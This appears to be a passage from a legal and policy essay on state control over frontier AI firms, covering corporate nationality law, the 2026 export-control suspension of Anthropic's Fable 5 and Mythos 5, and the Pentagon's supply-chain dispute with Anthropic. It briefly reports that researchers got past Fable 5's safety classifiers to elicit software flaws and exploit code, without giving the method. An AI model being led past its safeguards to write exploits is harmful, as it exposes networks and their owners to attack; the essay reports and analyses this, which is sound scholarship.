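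Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that states were the safer bet. In the part of his argument reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he pointed out that companies owe their legal existence and limited liability to governments. In an emergency, people turn to the government, not to Apple's chief executive. States also control the legitimate use of force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales.

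The Huawei example is good evidence for a power to withhold, because the American government stopped chip sales by companies it did not own, some of them foreign. But no official could have designed or made the chips. Bremmer's point about who makes the decisions concerns the right to manage, which jurisdiction mostly leaves with the company, so the two men disagree less than they seem to. In his original essay, quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, Bremmer had also conceded that the companies "face constraints on their power to act".

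Governments have since tightened some of those constraints. In *Digital Disintegration*, Stephen Weymouth describes how states have used export controls on advanced chips, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms to get more control over AI. He sees these measures as a response to the power a few private firms have over what AI requires. If he is right, more state coercion doesn't show that the companies are weak, since governments would have less reason to coerce companies they could safely ignore.

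By 2025 Bremmer had moved away from the idea of a simple contest between governments and Big Tech. In *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, he recalled that one of his 2021 scenarios had states reasserting control, and he introduced a new essay about the "fusion" of technological and state power. Such a fusion would make "our lead" a more accurate description, but it would not settle whether officials or executives had the final say.

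The idea of corporate sovereignty is most convincing from the viewpoint of a small country that rents its AI from abroad. If an American company closes the country's account, the country may have no court that can order it reopened and nothing the company badly needs. The US government has much more power over the company, because it can fine it, search its offices and prosecute its executives.

### Nationality and responsibility in international law

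International law has rules that connect companies to states, and politicians who speak of "our" companies could try to rely on them. One set determines a company's nationality. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The company was a Canadian holding company, founded in Toronto in 1911, that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium said that Belgians owned most of the shares and sued Spain on their behalf.

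Belgium was relying on diplomatic protection, which lets a state bring its own claim against another state for an injury to one of its nationals. The court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1, holding that the right to protect a company normally belongs to the state under whose laws it was formed and where it has its registered office. That state was Canada, which was free to stop pressing Spain and had done so years earlier. *Barcelona Traction*, a legal commentary on the judgment, interprets it as denying that states have any general right to protect their nationals as shareholders in a foreign company.

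By this rule OpenAI is American, no matter how much of it investors from Japan or the Emirates own. If another country unlawfully seized an OpenAI data center, the United States could bring a claim against that country, unless OpenAI had held the property through a foreign subsidiary. But OpenAI's nationality gives the United States no right to its weights, just as the power company's Canadian nationality did not make Canada the owner of its power stations in Catalonia.

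Other rules decide when a company's conduct counts as an act of a state. The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by a United Nations body of legal experts, cover this under the name of attribution. Four of them matter most for AI companies:

- **Article 4** covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. If an army unit uses a commercial model to attack a hospital's network, the attack is an act of the state.
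- **Article 5** covers people and companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. A private firm that runs a prison is the usual example. An AI company with legal authority to decide visa applications would be another.
- **Article 8** covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The test is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that American money, training and weapons for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua were not enough to make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States.
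- **Article 11** covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterward. Iran did this when its leaders approved the student occupation of the American embassy in 1979 and decided to continue it.

An AI company that trains and sells models on its own initiative meets none of these tests. Bessent calls the companies' cooperation "voluntary", which falls short of instructions under Article 8. His statement that "we are in the lead" praises the companies' results, and the Commission distinguishes praise or general support from adopting conduct under Article 11.

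Even when a company meets one of the tests, the state becomes responsible for the company's act but gains no right to its model. If the government instructs a company to use its model to break into a foreign bank, the break-in becomes an act of the state, and the state may owe compensation for it, but the model still belongs to the company. Owning a company doesn't by itself make the state responsible for what the company does, because the Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless it meets one of the same tests.

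### A refusal, a move abroad and a resignation

Three invented cases show how well these definitions work. They use the companies from the earlier example, in which Y matches X after 1.5 months and a foreign rival matches X after 7 months.

Suppose X's government asks it to adapt its model for choosing bombing targets, and X refuses. The country's lead is still 7 months, because the refusal doesn't change what anyone has trained. The government can still withhold X's technology by forbidding X to sell to the rival, but it hasn't shown that it can direct X. If Y agrees to do the work instead, the government loses only 1.5 months. Competition at home can make up for some of the government's lack of power over any single company, unless all the companies refuse.

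Now suppose that a law allows the government to compel X, but X contests the order and the courts take a year to uphold it. The government had the legal power to direct X all along, but the rival caught up in month 7, five months before the courts upheld the order. A power over a lead is useful only if the state can use it before the lead runs out, and the American lead over Kimi K3 was 4.4 months.

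In the next case, X moves to a neutral country, and at first it could change only its place of incorporation and registered office. Under the *Barcelona Traction* rule, its old country would no longer have the right to protect it. But the researchers and servers would still be where they were, and the old government could still regulate them, so Reich would say that nothing important had changed.

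If X then moves its staff and copies its weights to servers abroad, the old government loses most of its power over X. Its best chance to use the power to withhold comes before the weights leave the country. Afterward, it can punish X only through whatever property, customers and suppliers X still has there.

This case also shows that the definition of a national lead doesn't specify which companies count as "the country's companies." If a company belongs to the country where it is incorporated, the old country's lead falls to 5.5 months on the day X files its papers. If it belongs to the country where its work is done, the lead stays at 7 months until the researchers leave. The second rule is more useful for judging what a government can do, because a government has far more control over a data center on its own territory than over a company that only has a registered address there.

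In the last case X stays where it is, but thirty of its researchers resign in month 1 and join the foreign rival. They take no files, but they remember which experiments failed, and the rival reaches X's level in month 4 instead of month 7. The country has lost three months of its lead, although X still has all of Honoré's incidents of ownership over its model. The loss counts as leakage, which includes lawful ways for capability to pass abroad, but a power to withhold would not have prevented it, because X gave the rival nothing. The government would have needed some power over where the researchers could work, or X would have had to give them a reason to stay.

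## Export controls and the power to withhold

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order cut off foreign users within hours, but it also cut off Anthropic's American customers.

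### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners to use in defending networks. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers (smaller AI systems) that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

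Researchers at Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic and also a competitor, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon, and said that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model (relayed in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

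In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any export or transfer of its top AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments. The order therefore applied to a bank in Paris, an Indian student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so Anthropic can't see who sent them. So that night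 it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

Two weeks of talks followed, while more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

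On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick cited in his letter: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, but he gave no criteria for deciding when either had happened.

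### How one letter can create a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally looks up its product on the bureau's list and checks whether it needs a license for the destination.

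No entry on that list covered Anthropic's models. The Biden administration wrote one for the weights of the most advanced closed models in a January 2025 rule, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but they usually covered sales to particular buyers.

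Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. A company that receives one has good reason to obey it before contesting it, because a willful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

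### Whether using a model is an export

Export license requirements apply only to exports, but American law counts some transfers that never cross a border as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The table applies the rules to four situations involving a French citizen who is not a permanent resident of the United States.

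| What happens | What the French citizen receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to her company in France | The whole model | Yes |
| She works directly with the weights as an engineer in San Francisco | The technology itself | Probably, as a deemed export |
| She asks Fable 5 a question from an office in Chicago | An answer | Doubtful |
| She asks Fable 5 a question from an office in Lyon | An answer | Doubtful |

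Almost everyone the June order affected was in one of the last two situations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that asking the model a question does not release it, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can't easily read, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it.

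The bureau had also taken a consistent position on cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Lawyers still relied on these opinions in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. The bill is some evidence that the bureau lacked this power, but the bureau's own opinions are better evidence, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

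Commerce could reply that a model's answers alone can give away part of its ability through distillation, which Anthropic itself had complained about. But the exclusion for object code applies no matter how easy it is to recover the source code. The bureau would need a reason to treat distillation differently, and it has not yet put one into a rule.

A better argument for the government is that the model's answers could be exports, because they reach the user. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so if Fable 5 gave a user in Lyon instructions for building one, those instructions could be an export even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

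This theory covers only dangerous answers, so a harmless one, such as a recipe, would not need a license. Rozenshtein therefore thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. Commerce could have fixed this with a better letter, but it would then have had to defend its view of the filters with evidence.

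### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Even if using a model is an export, Commerce needed authority to require a license for it. Lutnick cited a section of the regulations and a section of the Act. The latter lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by telling a company that it needs a license, and is not limited to particular countries. But Congress expected several agencies to identify these technologies together and to let the public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it.

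The section of the regulations lets the bureau require a license without that process when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking ability gave Commerce some factual basis for this worry. But they know of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

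Commerce could answer that a Chinese agency can open an account in Singapore or pay someone in Canada to ask its questions. This is a fair reason to look beyond the named countries, but taken to its limit, it would make the list of countries pointless, because almost any product can pass through a third country. Neither section clearly provides the worldwide and immediate control that Commerce wanted.

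In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's practical case persuasive. If officials think a bypass may give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical question afterward. An order of a few days would be easy to defend on this basis, but the argument weakens the longer the order lasts without a hearing or a stated standard.

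No court ruled on whether the order was legal. The Act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually sue federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress allowed. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The order was effective for eighteen days despite its doubtful legal support.

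### What the order kept from China

The order took effect within a few hours because Anthropic offered the models only through hosted access, which it could switch off. That is fast enough to matter even when the national lead is only four or five months.

The order also gave Commerce leverage. To get its models back on sale, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to some future models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. This gave the government some influence over how Anthropic develops its models, although a June 2 executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

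Losing access mostly hurt people who posed no threat. Legion lost a model it was using to build its product. The security experts who signed the open letter wanted to use the models to find and fix flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or remedy under their contracts. The approved list of June 26 reduced the harm, but it favored large institutions that officials already trusted.

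The order also applied to only one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, so a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could switch to it the same evening. The strongest version of GPT-5.5 was level with Fable 5 in Epoch AI's July figures. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, some people suspected a grudge. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. OpenAI did limit its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, releasing it on June 26 only to a small group of approved partners.

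It is unclear how much capability the order withheld from anyone. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the exploit in Amazon's report, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The result also concerns only one technique, so someone might still have got more out of Fable 5. But if the result is right, the order did not deny China the ability that Amazon had reported.

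*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. A government can restrict a model based on how much it adds to what an adversary can already get, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, because nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. The June order is hard to justify on either ground. Anthropic's results suggest that the Fable 5 bypass added very little, and if a dangerous ability is enough, Commerce should have restricted GPT-5.5 too.

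The order makes more sense if officials feared that further bypasses would give users access to Mythos 5's hacking skills, which no other model had. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a bypass, but officials may reasonably have wanted to act before anyone did.

The order also could not slow Chinese companies' own research. Sixteen days after Lutnick lifted the restrictions, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which reduced the American lead to 4.4 months.

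### Published weights and free speech

The export regulations do not apply to most published technology and software, meaning material that anyone can get and share freely. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because the public could get only the model's answers, while the weights stayed secret.

The exception fits open-weight models much better, and a foreign company generally needs no license to download one. The Biden administration's rule did not restrict open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little.

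Commerce could narrow the exception by changing the regulations. In 2020 it did this for computer files that let a machine produce the main parts of a gun, so those files are now controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights could stop American companies from publishing new models. It could not recall the copies people already have, and it would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

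Such a rule would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, even for researchers who wanted to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they ruled. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

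Model weights have a weaker claim to constitutional protection than Bernstein's program, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A model's answers have a stronger claim because people read them. Appeals courts still disagree about when the Constitution protects code, and in August 2026 litigants asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. Even if the Court ruled for them, the government could defend a narrow restriction on national security grounds.

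### Researchers who leave

Export law can also apply to what people know. Telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as a release even if no document changes hands. If the thirty researchers in the earlier example described controlled work to their new employer, they could be breaking the law. But the rules do not cover a person's general skill and experience, and officials would have trouble proving what someone said in a meeting abroad.

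The Commerce Department can also require Americans to get a license before they help with certain foreign projects. It did so in October 2022 for advanced chipmaking in China, and some American engineers there had to stop work. A similar rule for AI would apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they went, but not to a Chinese researcher who had gone home.

Controls on foreign staff can speed up the loss of knowledge. Rozenshtein warns that barring Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. In the longer run, American companies would find it harder to hire researchers from abroad, since those who can't work on the best model in San Francisco have more reason to join a competitor in Beijing.

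### Secret patents

Export controls generally leave Americans free to share technology with one another. The government can impose stricter secrecy under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent, officials check whether publishing the invention might harm national security. If a defense agency decides it would, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes. An inventor who reveals the invention can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

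About 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years. Some have covered computing. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The government withdrew the order after a public outcry.

The Act is a poor way to withhold a frontier model. It could apply to a new training method described in a patent application, but a company can avoid this by not applying, and AI developers already keep many of their best methods as trade secrets. An order would probably not stop a company from selling access to a model either, because using the model does not show a customer how the company trained it.

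### Information that is secret from the start

The government can't simply classify a private company's model. Under the executive order that governs ordinary classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them secret unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without an official's decision, no matter who discovered it or paid for the work.

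The government has occasionally applied the born-secret rule to private work. In 2001 the Energy Department applied it to a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. The best-known dispute began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

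The rule covers AI only where it involves nuclear technology. If a model worked out an unpublished feature of a nuclear bomb, its answer would arguably be secret from the moment it appeared, and a company that knowingly passed that answer to a customer could be committing a crime. A model that finds flaws in web browsers is not covered, so Commerce could not have used the rule against Fable 5.

Congress could pass a similar law for dangerous AI capabilities. It would apply to every American company that reached them, which would avoid the main weakness of the June order. But few people outside government have a legitimate use for a bomb design, while thousands of companies need to find the flaws in their own software. A born-secret rule for AI that finds such flaws would keep it from them for much longer than eighteen days. The rule would also stop being useful once a foreign company published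 a model with the same ability, which might take less than half a year at the pace of 2026.

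## Contracts, compulsion and voluntary accords

Export controls and secrecy orders can stop a company from passing on what it has made, but they don't let the government choose what the company makes or set the terms on which the military uses it. For that, the government needs the power to direct the company. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, tried to use that power on Anthropic. On February 24, 2026, he gave the company three days to let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from Pentagon business, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

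This account of the meeting comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits that followed. The government did not dispute the account. It carried out only the first threat, so no court has decided whether the second was lawful.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed most of it many times. Its most common tool is the priority order. When an official attaches a priority rating to a purchase, the supplier must accept the order and fill it before any unrated order that would delay it. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, many of them for routine supplies. A rated order to an AI company could mean that the Pentagon's requests run first when the servers are full. A supplier that willfully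 ignores a rated order faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but the responsible executive could also go to prison for up to a year.

The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. He could, for example, tell cloud companies to set aside a fifth of their AI chips for military work. Before controlling the general civilian market in a material, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't meet its needs with less disruption. Officials have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War, though in April 2020 they used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

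The government can also use the Act to demand information. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Such reports don't let officials decide what a company trains, but officials would struggle to direct a company without knowing what it is training.

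The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Hegseth could therefore have used the Act to demand a service from Anthropic, but not to take the weights.

### Supplying a model on terms the company rejects

The government would first cite the text of the Act, which lets the president require anyone capable of filling a defense order to accept it. Anthropic was clearly capable, since the Pentagon was already using Claude. The government could also cite a precedent for making companies serve an unwanted customer. In January 2001, several gas suppliers stopped selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy, because they feared it would not pay. President Clinton used the Act to make them continue, and President Bush kept the order in force for about two more weeks.

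But the gas suppliers objected to the buyer's credit, while Anthropic objected to two uses of its product. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its limits were regular terms, since every version of its usage policy for the Pentagon had contained them. The government could reply that the phrase refers to things like price and delivery, and that no supplier should be able to avoid a defense order by writing an exception into its standard contract. Commerce could also rewrite the regulation.

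The outcome would probably have depended on how much work the government demanded. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what users asked on Pentagon systems or shut the model down there, so it had no technical means of enforcing them. The government's case would have been strongest if Hegseth had wanted only to remove the limits from the contract, because Anthropic would have had to give up a legal right but would not have had to write any code.

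If Claude's training led it to refuse some military tasks, the Pentagon would need a different model. Anthropic could then argue that the government was ordering a product the company had never sold. It could also argue that forcing a company to train a model with other values violates the First Amendment, although courts have not settled whether training a model is speech.

In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to build ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to make them with Ventec, a small manufacturer, and it soon had a $489 million contract for 30,000. The case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if General Motors had refused.

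If the Act didn't give the president enough power, he could not easily claim more on his own authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike, because no law authorized it. Even a lawful order to train a model would be hard to enforce. Officials can check whether a factory has delivered 30,000 ventilators, but they would struggle to tell whether reluctant researchers had trained the best model they could, and those researchers could resign.

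### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

Before the dispute, the military and Anthropic had worked together closely. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After an 18-month review, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

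In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company said that AI enabled things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

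Hegseth objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. He told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. The Pentagon's best evidence for this objection is Under Secretary Emil Michael's testimony about a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. The military could avoid the problem by buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easy, but the Pentagon wanted both Anthropic's model and the right to set the terms.

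Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

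Yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here" on a contract. In April, Amodei discussed Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model, according to news reports cited in the ruling.

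### Two courts and two supply chain laws

Each law sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. They produced opposite results.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
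| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Latest decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case went on. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. His threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against him because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which conflicted with its designation as a danger. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

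The appeals court considered a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude simply by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but thought those intentions didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked.

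Henderson's worry seems justified. The National Law Review points out that a software supplier could now count as a risk because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay or send out updates. A government with this much discretion over who counts as a risk can pressure a supplier without proving it did anything wrong.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court thought the contract dispute explained the Pentagon's decision, because officials had tolerated Anthropic's public statements about AI safety for years. The dispute is a plausible reason for taking Claude off military systems, but a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. That instruction was among the measures before Judge Lin.

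For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies can still buy it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

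### How much the government can buy

The government has more influence over a supplier that needs its money. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government and could hardly survive a quarrel with the Pentagon. The frontier developers have many other customers. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and the Pentagon offered OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $100 million would be about 0.25% of its annual revenue.

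Exclusion can cost a company much more than the contract it loses. Contractors use AI across their businesses, and the rule against Claude covers anything they use "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that includes, for example, a missile maker's accounting software. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely because of this uncertainty. Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures took effect, its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars.

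Investors did not seem to think the exclusion would ruin Anthropic. It was still in force when the company raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). That is about 400 times the most Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic also kept its two limits. The case only partly tests what exclusion can do, because Judge Lin had blocked Hegseth's much wider ban, and a company with less money might have given in.

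The Pentagon can also use its buying power to set the same terms for every supplier. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. The government could make up for one company's refusal by turning to a competitor, as in the earlier example of companies X and Y.

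Even so, a willing supplier keeps important decisions for itself. In March 2026 an OpenAI official said, "We control which models we deploy." A military customer can therefore have wide freedom to use a model but no say in which model OpenAI offers it or what OpenAI trains next. Those decisions matter more with AI than with most equipment because models go out of date quickly. The Claude models on Pentagon systems don't change after delivery, and to improve one, Anthropic has to train a replacement. If Anthropic stops supplying replacements, the military can be months behind the frontier even though its old copy still works.

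Employees can make it harder for a company to agree to the government's terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities. They supported a competitor against a customer their own employers wanted. If enough such employees threatened to leave, an executive might hesitate to accept a contract, though the brief alone is weak evidence that they would make that threat.

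### The June order and the September accord

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let officials test their most capable models before release. National security agencies use classified tests to decide which models the order covers. A developer can then give the government early access for up to 30 days, and officials may share that access with "trusted partners". The purpose is to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before hackers can use the new model against them.

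The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, notes that the order requires no license or safety test and gives the government no veto, so the developer decides when to release its model. Holding a model back for the full 30 days of government access could be expensive for a leading company, since models seldom lead for long. A developer can avoid most of that delay by giving officials access while it finishes its own preparations.

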